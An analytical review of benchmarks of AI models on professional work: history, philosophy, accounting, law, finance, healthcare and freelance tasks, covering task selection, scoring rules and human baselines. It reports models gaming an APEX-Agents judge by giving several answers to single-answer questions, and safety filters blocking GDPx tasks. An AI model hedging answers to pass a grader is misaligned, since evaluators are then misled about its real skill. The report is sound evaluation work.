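A high score on a school history exam can hide serious weaknesses. In *Lost in Historical Time?*, Trzoss, Dudzic and colleagues (2026) tested models on the Polish *matura*, the exam at the end of secondary school. The models scored near the maximum. When they made mistakes, they had often reasoned from what a source said instead of analysing it, and they sometimes put events in the wrong period. They also did consistently worse on Polish history than on world history. A historian reading a king's proclamation asks who wrote it and why, so a model that accepts its claims without question has failed at a basic part of the profession.

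*Can LLMs Act as Historians?* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) contains harder questions about the examinations that selected China's officials for over 1,300 years. Six historians wrote the questions, the answers and 10,891 scoring criteria, working from 125 references. One question asks what scholars have said about the examinations' role in the great social changes between the Tang and Song dynasties. An answer earns five points for describing the theory of the Japanese historian Naito Konan, who argued in the early twentieth century that the examination system changed fundamentally. He argued that the examinations still favoured aristocrats under the Tang but selected for learning and political judgement under the Song.

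A model can earn the points without deciding whether Naito was right. Where historians disagree, the reference answer lists the competing views, and a correct answer describes the debate accurately. A model therefore gets little credit for advancing the debate. The team also dropped questions that were too subjective or too contested for stable criteria, which removed much of what historians argue about.

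Models struggled even to describe scholars' debates. Most met between 2% and 12% of the criteria on integrating scholars' viewpoints, and the best met 23%. The weakness is probably real, since all 18 models did badly, but only 97 criteria test it and they barely affect the overall score. Gao and colleagues also found that models often failed to notice that a term had changed its meaning between periods, and reached conclusions without a full chain of evidence or a correct timeline.

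About 20 history professors and doctoral students provided a human baseline, some working from memory and some with reference books. The table compares them with two of the best models.

| | Explaining terms | Factual questions | Historical reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Historians, from memory | 35.0 | 22.0 | 31.0 | 29.3 |
| Historians, with books | 74.0 | 52.0 | 56.0 | 60.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 35.6 | 39.6 | 27.3 | 34.2 |
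| Qwen3-235B | 31.2 | 36.9 | 33.8 | 34.0 |

Historians who could consult their books scored only 61%, so a model's 34% looks less weak than it would against a standard of 100%. Both models also scored slightly higher than historians working from memory. Gao and colleagues conclude that models are competitive at reasoning and lag on terms and facts, but their figures support the claim about reasoning only in comparison with historians who can't look anything up. Against historians with books, the models trailed least on factual questions, by about 12 points, compared with 22 on reasoning and 38 on terms.

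Some caution about the scores is also reasonable, because the judge, DeepSeek-R1, was one of the models tested and came near the top. The benchmark penalises anachronism, but the paper's English example dates the 46th year of the Qianlong emperor's reign to 1749 instead of 1781.

### Are high humanities scores deserved?

Models did extremely well on another part of the same benchmark, which required them to write an "eight-legged essay", the rigidly structured composition that examination candidates wrote under the Ming and Qing dynasties. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max scored 87%, and most models met nearly all the criteria for classical writing. The rubric for one such essay gives five points for including the four opening sections in the correct form and deducts 60 for failing to mark taboo characters, such as those in emperors' names. Writing these essays takes real skill at following rules, but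 the same models mostly scored below 30% when they had to explain the examinations.

*Xpertbench* reports humanities scores as high as 83%, probably in part because of its criteria. In the script about Confucius and Socrates, a model earns 20 points for presenting the two men's most famous ideas, which any leading model knows. A generous judge could also easily find the plot "clever".

GPT-5.2 scored 76% in the humanities on *Xpertbench* but 14% on the history questions. The history questions are highly specialised, and the models answered them without search in the main test, so the gap doesn't prove that the 76% is too generous. Historians and philosophers could check this by marking ordinary student essays with the *Xpertbench* rubrics. If those essays also scored around 80%, the rubrics would be too lenient to show expert skill.

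Philosophy has even fewer agreed answers. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld et al., 2025) therefore collects expert ratings of arguments instead of conclusions. Philosophers may never agree on whether utilitarianism is true, but they can often agree that a particular objection to it fails. The experts rated 951 critiques of short texts on qualities such as correctness, strength and how central the disputed point is.

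One text claims to derive a moral conclusion from facts alone, which many philosophers consider impossible:

1. Aunt Dahlia thinks that Bertie ought, morally, to marry Madeline.
2. Whatever Aunt Dahlia believes is true.
3. So Bertie ought to marry her.

The first premise only reports a belief, so a critic who objects that it already contains an "ought" is mistaken. Someone who says that Ptolemy believed the sun circles the Earth has not said that it does. The problem is the second premise, because to say that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true is to say, among other things, that people ought to do whatever she thinks they ought to do.

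Three experts rated the mistaken objection between 0 and 0.1 for strength, while Claude Opus 4 gave it 0.9 and full marks for correctness. The model linked the word "ought" to a familiar fallacy without checking whether the premise made a moral claim. Cooper and colleagues say this was one of its largest errors, but fairly typical in that it reached a wrong conclusion with little reasoning. Giving models worked examples made them reason more thoroughly and prevented some of these failures, but built-in step-by-step reasoning did not usually improve the ratings they gave.

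The experts' ratings suggest that the method can work. Four experts rated a critique of approval voting, in which people vote for every candidate they approve of. Their ratings of its strength ranged from 0.55 to 0.94, but their overall ratings ranged only from 0.27 to 0.35. They divided the credit differently but agreed that the critique was sound and not very damaging. However, Emery Cooper supplied 946 of the 1,458 ratings and the standard for ranking the models, so a "correct" judgement in this dataset is largely one that she shares.

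### Which failures a short-answer test would catch

The same kinds of failure recur across the four fields, in different proportions.

| Failure | Example | Would a short-answer test catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| Missing knowledge | weak answers on the lesser-known Liao and Jin dynasties | yes, if it covers the subject |
| An early error that spoils the rest | a misread span in a beam design | often, because the final answer is wrong |
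| Distraction by retrieved material | lower scores with web search | only if the model can search and ends up with a wrong answer |
| Omission | a liquidity plan that names no assumptions | rarely |
| Unusable form | a drawing that no reviewer would sign | no |

ByteDance's *Xpertbench* reports that models seldom make simple factual errors. The main failures it describes are getting a principle wrong near the start and building on it, and collecting so much from the web that the model loses track of the analysis. This account is plausible, but the paper gives no counts for either failure, so it is unclear how common they are.

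One of its science tasks shows how an early error can lead to a wrong final answer. A laboratory has inserted pieces of DNA into a circular carrier of about 9.5 kilobases and wants to know how many of 20 bacterial colonies contain an empty carrier. An enzyme should cut each circle into pieces whose lengths add up to the circle's total length. But the first strain of bacteria chemically marks its DNA, which blocks the enzyme, and the uncut circles appear near the 10-kilobase line, close to the length of an empty carrier. A model that doesn't account for this will count all 20 carriers as empty. In a second strain, which doesn't mark its DNA, the pieces add up to far more than 9.5 kilobases, so none are empty.

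A short-answer test would penalise this error more than the rubric does, because an answer of "100% empty" would get no marks. Of the rubric's 270 points, only 10 are for stating that the share is zero, while 37 are for general facts about how bacteria mark and protect their DNA. A model that knows these facts but misreads the experiment could still get a respectable score. When a task depends on a single conclusion, a rubric score can hide the fact that the model got that conclusion wrong.

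PRBench provides better evidence on distraction. In late 2025, Akyürek and colleagues ran five models on its hard tasks with and without web search.

| Model | Finance, no search | Finance, search | Law, no search | Law, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.266 | 0.207 | 0.297 | 0.255 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.323 | 0.290 | 0.294 | 0.281 |
| GPT-5 | 0.394 | 0.382 | 0.377 | 0.383 |
| Grok 4 Fast Reasoning | 0.314 | 0.333 | 0.325 | 0.374 |
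| o3 | 0.336 | 0.347 | 0.352 | 0.398 |

Akyürek and colleagues attribute the losses to models that relied on their sources instead of giving a coherent answer. They ran each test only once, so the smallest differences mean little. But for every model, search helped more, or hurt less, in law than in finance. This may be because legal answers more often depend on a particular case or statute that the model can look up, while a treasurer's question depends more on reasoning through a plan.

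Gao and colleagues report that, on the historians' benchmark, giving models retrieved documents worked less well than telling them to act as professional historians. They blame irrelevant or noisy passages. Yet in the main results, 13 of the 17 models with usable scores did better with the documents than with the plain prompt, assuming both tests used the same questions. Retrieval seems to help most models with specialised history, though less than it should.

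Omissions and errors lose the same points on a rubric, so they are easy to confuse. In the tests by Ruan and colleagues, models covered most of the checklist but got much of it wrong, and telling a model to be more thorough would not fix that. In PRBench's treasurer task, by contrast, most of the criteria concern things an answer might leave out, so a checklist in the prompt could help a good deal.

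How much an exam would catch also depends on the field. In the history benchmark, 59% of the criteria concern the organisation of facts, and short questions could test many of those facts. In finance, short answers earn most of the marks in the comparison of two defence companies but very few in the liquidity plan. In engineering, an exam can test the calculation but not whether a builder could work from the drawing.

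Rubrics can also miss problems of form, such as excessive length. On PRBench, Claude Sonnet 4.5's answers were nearly twice as long as the best ones, and Kimi K2 Thinking earned a similar finance score with far fewer words. Length hardly affects the score, but it would matter to a client who is paying someone to read the advice.

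## Whether the gaps show missing skill or the choice of hard tasks

Models' failures on these benchmarks are real, but the people who build benchmarks often choose tasks because models fail them. Keeping only tasks that current models fail (selection against models) lowers scores without any change in what the models can do.

### How selection lowers a score

Specialists proposed questions for Humanity's Last Exam, and the organisers rejected those that existing models could answer, which were roughly four in five. The best score on the finished exam in early 2025 was 8%.

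ByteDance told its experts to write tasks with low estimated pass rates, then removed those that current models found too easy, according to *Xpertbench*. Akyürek and colleagues kept all of PRBench's tasks but also reported scores on a "Hard" half, which they chose by the models' average scores. The best finance score was 0.39 on that half and 0.51 on the full set. If one model got both scores, it must have averaged 0.63 on the other half, so its apparent skill in finance depends heavily on which tasks are counted.

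Task selection can also make equal models look unequal. Suppose that models A and B each reliably solve 600 of 1,000 tasks, and that B is just as likely to solve a task that A fails as one that A solves.

| | B solves | B fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A solves | 360 | 240 | 600 |
| A fails | 240 | 160 | 400 |

If the builder drops the 600 tasks that A solves, A scores 0% on the remaining 400 and B scores 60% (240 of 400). Someone who sees only those 400 tasks will think B is far better.

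The 0% score shows that A cannot do these 400 tasks, and a list of them would be useful to A's developer. It doesn't show how often such tasks come up at work, because A would score 0% whether the builder had dropped 600 tasks or six. It also doesn't show that A is worse than B or than a person. An accountant who could solve 600 of the original tasks, and whose failures were independent of A's, would also score about 60% on the remaining 400.

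Real cases are less extreme, partly because models share weaknesses. If B could solve only 100 of the 400 tasks, it would score 25%. Models are also inconsistent. If A had a 60% chance of solving any task on any attempt, the tasks it failed once would be no harder for it than the others, and it would score about 60% on them on a second attempt. PRBench selects its Hard half by the average score of many models, which spreads the disadvantage among them, so the ranking on that half is more trustworthy than the scores themselves.

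Selecting tasks that are hard for one company's models is riskier. Mercor's *Benchmarking methodology* warns that one health benchmark's examples were deliberately hard for OpenAI models, which partly confounds comparisons with other companies' models.

### An accounting benchmark built from the hardest tasks

*APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) describes a bookkeeping benchmark that Mercor, a company that hires professionals to build tests and training data for AI, worked on with the finance software company Ramp. Its 160 tasks are set in ten invented companies at the end of a month, when accountants check the records and close the books. The 42 accountants who built it had a median of 11 years' experience. They solved each task and wrote rubrics with about 14 equally weighted criteria. A model needs seven or eight files per task on average, but the requests are short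 and generally don't name them.

In a public example, a law firm wanted to know whether it had correctly recorded the costs it paid on behalf of clients. It had wrongly booked $23,500 in contract attorney fees as an expense instead of an asset. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 found the relevant bills but never opened the document that determined how to treat them. It reported that the ledger needed no adjustment and met 11 of the 24 criteria.

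The team started with 599 tasks, but leading models scored consistently high on them. It therefore ran Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, and kept the ten companies where these models scored lowest on each company's 16 hardest tasks. On the final benchmark, the best model, Claude Fable 5, met 56.4% of the criteria. The same accountants' work could therefore have been used to report either high scores or a large gap, depending on which tasks were kept.

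The team also removed 24 tasks in which the model was supposed to refuse or ask for missing information. Benchek and colleagues acknowledge that staff accountants constantly have to judge when to ask a question, so the benchmark may be easier than the job in this respect.

They also acknowledge that the filter may have lowered the scores of the three models used for filtering and their relatives. But they doubt that it determined the ranking, because Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the successors to two of those models, came first and third. This reply is only partly convincing, since a model can come first even if the filter lowered its score by several points.

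The benchmark's results allow a rough check of the filter's effect. An eleventh company, the law firm, was the easiest of those that qualified, and ten of its tasks became a public practice set. The four tested models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, whose models did the filtering, scored an average of 10.2 points higher on the practice set than on the main benchmark. The other five models scored only 3.1 points higher, and Muse Spark 1.1 dropped from second place on the main benchmark to fourth on the practice set. The filter would produce this pattern, but the evidence is weak. With ten tasks, a model's average has a standard error of seven or eight points, and xAI's Grok 4.5 gained 10.3 points although no xAI model took part in the filtering.

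Choosing tasks for their difficulty can also bring in tasks with wrong answer keys, as it probably did in Humanity's Last Exam. Benchek and colleagues tested for this by giving 20 tasks to accountants who had not seen them. The accountants' answers differed from the key on only 3 of 276 criteria, all in one task, so wrong keys are unlikely to explain much of the gap between 56.4% and 100%.

### Twelve accountants and Claude Opus 5

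Mercor then tested 12 licensed junior accountants, who had about five and a half years of experience on average (Barton, 2026, *Human Baselines for Benchmarks*). They worked on four month-end tasks, simplified from APEX-Accounting. In each, they had to search a company's files for the right numbers, do the calculations and deliver a table of results.

Working without AI, the accountants scored about 37% on average. Their scores on individual tasks ranged from 0% to about 90%, and most attempts took between 30 minutes and three hours. Claude Opus 5 scored 100% on all 20 of its attempts and finished each in under ten minutes. Mercor had planned to measure how much AI helped the accountants, but the model already scored 100% alone, which left no room for improvement.

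The models' lead is recent. GPT-4o scored close to zero on these tasks, OpenAI's o3 passed the accountants' average in spring 2025, and GPT-5 reached about 69%. Some cheaper models, such as Qwen3.5-122B, still score below the accountants.

Barton also compares costs. At the median US accountant's wage, the accountants cost $10.35 per criterion met, against $0.21 for Claude Opus 5, a ratio of 49. Part of the gap arises because the model met about 2.7 times as many criteria (100/37). The remaining factor of about 18 is the difference in cost per attempt. The comparison leaves out the cost of reviewing the model's table, which a firm would probably still pay because it can't know in advance that every figure is right.

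### Why the accountants scored so low

The people who wrote the tasks had predicted scores of 30% for a junior accountant and 55% for a mid-level one. The juniors did slightly better than predicted, so the accountants' average of 37% does not necessarily mean they were bad at their jobs.

Barton's explanation is that the tasks had drifted away from normal work. Their authors wanted to stump models, so they kept adding realistic requirements that were easy to miss. These requirements built on one another, and one overlooked number could ruin most of the table. One author thought that the traps were realistic but that "the conditions and the scoring are what drove the results".

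A simple calculation shows how much this kind of scoring can matter. Suppose that a table has ten figures, each depending on the one before, and that somebody gets each step right with probability *p*. A figure is correct only if every step up to it was correct, so the expected share of correct figures is

(*p* + *p*² + … + *p*¹⁰) / 10.

With *p* = 0.8 the expected score is 36%, and with *p* = 0.99 it is 95%. A person who gets four steps in five right would score about the same as the accountants did. The numbers are invented, but they show how a moderate difference in care at each step can produce a large difference in the final score. That difference is partly real and partly an effect of the scoring. A month-end table with one early error may be useless, but in an office a colleague would often catch the error before it spread.

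The accountants had no colleagues to ask and no background knowledge of the firm. Someone who has closed the same company's books for two years knows which supplier sends duplicate invoices and where last year's adjustments are. The study removed this advantage, which accountants normally have over the model. It also left out talking to clients and deciding what to ask them. Barton accepts that the tasks tested what models do best, searching through files and following detailed instructions, and says the results don't mean accountants are replaceable.

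Twelve accountants and four tasks are too few to estimate the human average precisely, but none of the accountants matched Claude Opus 5 on any task. The result is good evidence that the model is better than a junior accountant at finding and combining numbers in an unfamiliar company's files, though it is much weaker evidence about the rest of the job.

Mercor has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells expert data. *The AI Productivity Index for Accounting* advertises more than 50,000 of the company's ready-made tasks in over 30 fields, built by the same network of experts. A benchmark that models fail helps to sell such data. A study in which models beat accountants doesn't obviously do so, but Barton concludes from it that benchmarks should move to work that used to be impossible or too expensive. Such tasks can take many experts tens of hours to build, and Mercor supplies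 those experts. An independent group could check the result fairly cheaply, since the study needed only 12 participants.

### The defence of hard tasks

A benchmark builder who wants to compare the best models has a good reason to drop easy tasks, because a task that all of them solve adds the same amount to every score. If Mercor had kept all 599 tasks, its benchmark might have been close to saturation from the start.

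SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, took this reasoning furthest in *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026), which introduced a benchmark of 206 tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, biology, finance and law. Fourteen specialised data companies helped to make the tasks. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 12%. Kan and colleagues left out government, real estate and insurance because they expect AI to earn most of its early revenue elsewhere. They argue that it takes expertise to write tasks that models rarely solve and that are "hard for the right reasons", and they criticise other benchmark builders for including unfair tasks.

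The low scores at launch left room to measure improvement. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 19.3% and Claude Fable 5.2 16.4% by 26 November, less than four weeks after the launch. Scores could not have risen that much on a benchmark where the best models already scored 95%.

But very hard tasks can fail to separate models too. On the curve that Epoch AI uses for its capability index, the number of equally hard tasks needed to detect a small difference between two models is proportional to

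1 / (*p*(1 − *p*)),

where *p* is the models' typical score. This is 4 at a score of 50% and about 9.5 at 12%, so a benchmark with scores around 12% needs about 2.4 times as many tasks. The figure is exactly the same at 88%. For comparing today's models, a benchmark that is too hard is therefore no better than one that is equally far from 50% on the easy side. Its advantage is that it becomes more informative as models improve, while the easy one becomes less so.

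SemiAnalysis' *GDPx*, the benchmark's website, lists launch scores of 12.0% for Claude Opus 5.5, 10.9% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 9.6% for GPT-6 Astra. With 206 tasks, each score has a standard error of up to about 2.3 points, so the order of the three could easily be due to chance.

In finance and law, almost every model scored zero at launch, so the scores could not show which was better. The main ranking requires a complete solution in those two fields, but Kan and colleagues later published a second ranking that gives partial marks. The scoring rule can matter as much as the choice of tasks. On APEX-Accounting, Claude Fable 5 met 56.4% of the criteria but fully solved only 9.5% of the tasks on a single attempt. Under all-or-nothing scoring, Mercor's 12 accountants would all have scored zero, because none produced a perfect table.

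Safety filters also lower some GDPx scores, regardless of the model's skill or the choice of tasks. Companies attach these filters to their models, and they sometimes block tasks in cybersecurity, biology and alignment research. A blocked task counts as a failure. This scoring is reasonable for a customer who needs the work done, but it makes the total a poor measure of what the model could do.

### Distance from an expert

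A model that scores 56% is 44 points short of a perfect mark on the rubric. That doesn't make it a little over halfway to an expert, as people often assume, because experts may also fall short of a perfect mark. Historians with reference books, for example, scored only 61% on the benchmark about China's imperial examinations. Comparing a model with experts requires a human baseline, which is the score experts get on the same tasks under the same conditions.

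*Xpertbench* describes its results as a significant "expert-gap" because the best model scored 66%, but its results table lists only models' scores. The gap would be large if experts who had not written the tasks scored 90%, but the best model would already be ahead if they scored 60%. The experts' reference answers can't show which is true, because the rubrics were drafted from them. The reference answers in APEX-Accounting likewise score 100% by design.

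A single baseline can mislead as well. The accounting results include two very different ones.

| Who did the work | Tasks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Junior accountants | four simplified tasks | about 37% |
| Claude Opus 5 | four simplified tasks | 100% |
| Experts new to the tasks | 20 full tasks | matched the key on 98.9% of criteria |
| Claude Opus 5 | all the full tasks | 54.5% |

The last figure comes from Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks*, as of late September 2026. The model scored far above the juniors, who would presumably have done even worse on the full tasks, but far below the experts who rechecked the tasks. The 98.9% may overstate those experts' accuracy, because the aim was to find faults in the answer key, and Mercor may not have counted the experts' own mistakes. They may also have had more time. Still, the difference suggests that whether the model is "better than accountants"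 depends heavily on which accountants it is compared with and under what conditions.

Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that human baselines must be more rigorous and transparent for comparisons with AI to be meaningful, and offer a checklist for reporting them. At a minimum, readers need to know who took part, how they were chosen, what tools they had and how long they worked. How participants were paid also matters, because someone on a flat fee has little reason to spend a third hour on a hard task.

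Even a careful human baseline doesn't correct for how the tasks were selected. In the example with 1,000 tasks, the accountant and model A were equally good, but the accountant scored 60 points higher than A on the tasks that remained. Selecting tasks by human performance, as was done for GPQA Diamond, raises the experts' scores rather than lowering the model's.

To separate skill from selection, Mercor could draw a random sample from its original pool of 599 tasks, put back some of the 24 that required a question to the client, and give them to both models and mid-level accountants with a normal amount of time. If models did better than the accountants on the sample but worse on the 160 selected tasks, most of the apparent gap would come from the choice of tasks. If models did worse on both, it would be much harder to attribute the gap to that choice.

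## Whether a high score predicts good work in practice

A model can beat a careful human baseline on fairly chosen tasks and still do poorly on the job. People who doubt that set tasks can represent a job expect scores to fall as tests include more of the job. If they are right, a score on a test of well-defined tasks overstates how well a model would do the job. The score could still help an employer choose between models, provided the models rank in roughly the same order on less well-defined work.

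### Less help in the brief

Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that GDPval leaves out tasks that depend on extensive tacit knowledge, personal data, proprietary software or communication between people. GDPval also gives each model the full context in a single request, whereas a professional often has to work out what the task is.

Expert graders rated 89% of the public tasks as well specified, meaning the instructions were about as clear and detailed as they would expect in real work. They thought only 8% gave too little detail. But an expert may find a clear brief normal even if most real requests are a single line in an email.

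OpenAI tested how much the detail in GDPval's requests helps by shortening them to 42% of their original length on average. The shorter versions left out where to find data in the files, how to approach the problem and how to format the result. Expert graders found that GPT-5 did worse on them, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context. This is good evidence that GDPval scores depend partly on the detail in the requests. However, the experiment covered only GPT-5, so it doesn't show whether the models with the best GDPval scores also cope best with vague requests. Running all seven of the original models on both versions would show that.

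The shortened GDPval requests were still fairly long. Finley and colleagues count an average of 337 words in GDPval's public requests, so a request cut to 42% of that length would be about 140 words. Requests in their benchmark, DAYJOB, average 49 words in healthcare and 81 in finance. DAYJOB also supplies about 20 files per healthcare task and 26 per finance task, many of them irrelevant, compared with one or two per task in GDPval.

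### Bankers, consultants and lawyers

Another way to restore context is to build a whole project around the tasks, as in *APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026). Teams of professionals spent five to ten days acting out a client project, with one of them playing the client. They exchanged emails, did research and produced finished work, leaving an average of 166 files per project. Experts then wrote 480 tasks for agents to do with those files. The agents have mail, chat, calendar and office software but no web search.

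Most of the results that agents must deliver are short. In one task, the agent reports a company's price-earnings ratio, taking the share price from a valuation model and the earnings from the annual accounts. Experts estimated that the average task would take a professional 1.8 hours, far less than a DAYJOB task.

Mercor, which built the benchmark, also surveyed 227 bankers, consultants and lawyers. They spent only 47% of their time on the core activities of their jobs. The rest went to meetings, communication, administration, learning and unproductive time. The survey's breakdown of core activities guided the task writers, so even a perfect score would be weak evidence of how well a model would handle the other work.

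Each task has about four criteria, and an attempt passes only if it meets all of them. In January 2026, Gemini 3 Flash led with 24.0%, followed by GPT-5.2 with 23.0%. GPT-5.2 passed 40% of the tasks at least once in eight attempts, but only 11% on all eight. An employer would care more about the 11%, because picking the one good memo out of eight requires already knowing what a good memo looks like.

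Scores then rose quickly. Mercor's *Gemini 3.5 Flash tops all APEX-Agents leaderboards* reports 49.6% for that model. In early July, Mercor found that some models were raising their scores by giving several answers to questions that had only one. The judge checked only whether the right answer was present, so a model could calculate a company's value with both the mean and the median and pass if either was correct, whereas a banker would have to choose one.

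Bennett, Vidgen and colleagues (2026) describe how they repaired the benchmark in *Introducing APEX-Agents 1.1*. They cut it to 240 tasks, had experts check that each had a single answer, and gave hedged answers no credit. They also put more of the missing information into emails and other files. Claude Fable 5.1 led the new version with 68.6%. Claude Sonnet 5.5 later reached 75.5%, and Mercor's *APEX newsletter* lists Gemini 4 Argon at 82.4%. The clearer tasks raised scores, so the rise from 24.0% to 82.4% overstates how much the models improved.

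The revision also showed that models differ in how often they search for context. Gemini 3.8 Flash searched the project's messages in 93% of its attempts, while Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Sol searched them in only about 15%, even though their instructions included a note that useful information might be there. When Kimi K3 did search, its pass rate was about 30 percentage points higher than in attempts at the same task without a search. A test that puts all the necessary information in the brief would not reveal this difference, because the models would not need to search.

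### Work that code can check

A judge model marks the agents' work in APEX-Agents, so lenient marking could in principle explain some of the rise. *Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) avoids most of that risk by using code to compare the agent's result with an expert's. Experts in 55 fields contributed projects they had already completed, often over days or weeks, and the agent works on a virtual computer with the profession's software.

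For a machining task, for example, the program can first check whether the cutting tool would collide with anything. If it would, the work scores zero, however good the rest is. Otherwise, the program measures how far the finished surface would deviate from the correct shape. A minority of tasks, such as those that produce video, still need a model for grading, but the model answers only narrow yes-or-no questions.

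Code can only grade work against something definite, which limits the tasks the benchmark can include. Sun and colleagues would reject "Design an RPG game with monsters" because it has no objective target. They prefer asking the agent to reproduce an existing game, so that a program can compare the maps and characters. This task uses the tools of the job but leaves out deciding what to make, which a game designer would probably consider the main part.

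In June 2026, the best combination of model and agent software on *Agents' Last Exam* was GPT-5.5 running in OpenAI's Codex. It fully solved 24.0% of the public tasks, with 38.1% solved in the easiest group and none in the hardest. The same combination scores 82% on Terminal-Bench, a well-known, narrower test of command-line work, but only 23.3% on the 105 *Agents' Last Exam* tasks that don't require a graphical desktop. Its high Terminal-Bench score was therefore a poor guide to how much of this work it could finish. Claude Opus 5.5 is first on Snorkel AI's later leaderboard for *Agents' Last Exam*, with 38.2%.

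About three-quarters of Claude Opus 4.7's failures in Claude Code came from misunderstanding the task or choosing the wrong approach. Sun and colleagues blame a lack of specialised knowledge, which led agents to improvise scripts instead of using the profession's software. Another possible cause is that agents have had more practice with code than with a mouse and menus, in which case more knowledge of the field wouldn't help much.

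Three models ranked in the same order here as on GDPval, OpenAI's comparison with professionals. When all three ran in the same agent software, GPT-5.5 solved 21.1%, Claude Opus 4.7 15.1% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 14.1%. This is only slight evidence that GDPval predicts results here, because the order of three models would match by chance one time in six. The gaps also differed, as Claude Opus 4.7 led Gemini 3.1 Pro by 13 points on GDPval but by only one point here.

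### The question the client didn't ask

In one task from *DAYJOB: Tax*, which Surge AI released in October 2026, Anna is selling her condo and wants to know whether closing in October 2026 or January 2027 would be better for her taxes. US law lets a seller exclude up to $250,000 of profit from tax if she lived in the home for at least two of the five years before the sale. Anna moved out in August 2024. If she closed in January 2027, the five-year period would start in January 2022, so she would still have more than two years of residence to count. OpenAI's Astra correctly told her that either date would satisfy the rule.

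But sales are often delayed. If the sale closed at the end of August 2027, the five-year period would start in August 2022 and include barely two years of residence. If it closed any later, Anna could lose the exclusion. Claude Opus mentioned this deadline in all five of its attempts, while Astra mentioned it in none of its five. A short-answer question about the two dates would have given both models full marks.

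One task is not enough to rank two models, and Claude Opus 5.5 also made a serious mistake. It told a separating couple that they weren't legally married, without verifying it, and based its advice about their retirement accounts on that claim.

The benchmark has 50 such assignments, with a median of 30 files each. An attempt passes if it meets at least 95% of the criteria. At launch, Claude Sonnet 5.5 had the highest pass rate at 10.8%, compared with 9.6% for Claude Fable 5.1 and 9.2% for Claude Opus 5.5. With only 50 assignments, differences this small could easily be due to chance.

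Agents working in other fields also accept what a client or colleague tells them. In a DAYJOB healthcare task that Finley and colleagues describe, a clinician wants a quick look at lab results before sending home a patient with "textbook Bell's Palsy", a usually harmless facial weakness. The records mention neck pain after moving furniture and slightly slurred speech, which could mean a torn artery and a risk of stroke. GPT-5.6 Sol recognized that the neck pain might indicate a blood vessel problem but did not challenge the request. It reasoned, "I shouldn't question the diagnosis unless necessary", and concluded that discharging the patient was reasonable.

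### Whether the same models lead

DAYJOB's September results cover many of the models on Mercor's leaderboards, so they allow a rough comparison. APEX-1 is Mercor's simpler test, in which models answer each question from banking, law, consulting or medicine in a single reply. Scores in the table are percentages, and a dash means the model is not among the five that Mercor's overview lists for that test.

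| Model | APEX-1 | APEX-Agents 1.1 | DAYJOB: Finance | DAYJOB: Healthcare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 75.6 | – | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 74.0 | – | 14.8 | 7.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 73.8 | 68.6 | 19.8 | 9.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 73.1 | – | 5.5 | 1.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | – | 73.5 | 23.9 | 24.7 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | – | 67.8 | 2.8 | 0.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | – | 65.8 | 11.3 | 8.4 |

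The top four models on APEX-1 score within 2.5 points of each other, which is about the margin of error. On DAYJOB's finance tasks, the same models range from 2.3% to 19.8%. A firm that chose by APEX-1 score would have had no reason to avoid Muse Spark 1.2, which almost never produced fully correct work from a brief request. APEX-Agents includes whole workspaces, but its scores also failed to predict one large gap. Gemini 3.7 Flash nearly matched Claude Fable 5.1 on that benchmark but scored 17 points lower on DAYJOB's finance tasks.

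Part of this gap comes from the scoring. In the healthcare and finance versions of DAYJOB, an attempt passes only if it meets every criterion, and the median finance task has 57.5 of them. Suppose that a model meets each criterion with probability *p*, independently of the others. It then meets all *n* with probability

*pⁿ*.

With four criteria, as in a typical APEX-Agents task, a model with *p* = 0.97 passes 89% of the time and one with *p* = 0.94 passes 78%. With 57 criteria, they pass 18% and 3% of the time, so a small difference in *p* can produce a large difference in DAYJOB scores. How much that difference matters at work depends on which criteria the model missed, but DAYJOB weights them all equally. If an attempt has to meet only 90% of the criteria to pass, Claude Opus 5.5's pass rate in finance rises from 23.9% to 58.3%.

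Benchmarks rank models more similarly when their tasks involve similar working conditions. Among the 23 configurations that passed at least one DAYJOB task, the healthcare and finance rankings had a correlation of 0.82, although the two fields share little knowledge. The top five models on Mercor's accounting benchmark, which also has short requests and many files, finish in nearly the same order on DAYJOB's finance tasks (a correlation of 0.8). Five models are too few to be sure, but skill at working from a vague request seems to carry over from one profession to another.

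The agent can't talk to anyone in any of these tests. DAYJOB instructs the agent to produce its best work without asking for clarification, so an agent that would sensibly have phoned Anna gets no credit for that.

### Paid freelance work

The Remote Labor Index uses projects that real clients paid for. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI collected 240 of them from freelancers on Upwork. They include product animations, floor plans and data analysis, and the median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200, according to Scale AI. Human evaluators compare an AI agent's result with the freelancer's. The automation rate is the share of projects on which a reasonable client would consider the agent's work at least as good.

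A self-contained brief is less artificial in a test of freelance work than in an office test because, as Brand and Burnham point out, freelancers normally start with much less context than employees do. The agent still can't exchange drafts with the client, though. Brand and Burnham also note that the builders kept only projects that evaluators could judge by looking or listening, so most of the work is visual or audio. The index is therefore better evidence about design work than about legal work.

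The best agent at the launch in 2025 scored 2.5%. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, or 38 of the 240 projects, by July 2026. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gives 16.1%. The table compares these results with the best earlier evidence on the same models.

| Model | GDPval, wins or ties | Agents' Last Exam | Remote Labor Index |
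|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 70.9% | – | 2.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | 24.0% | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | – | 15.8% | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | – | 22.0% | 15.8% |

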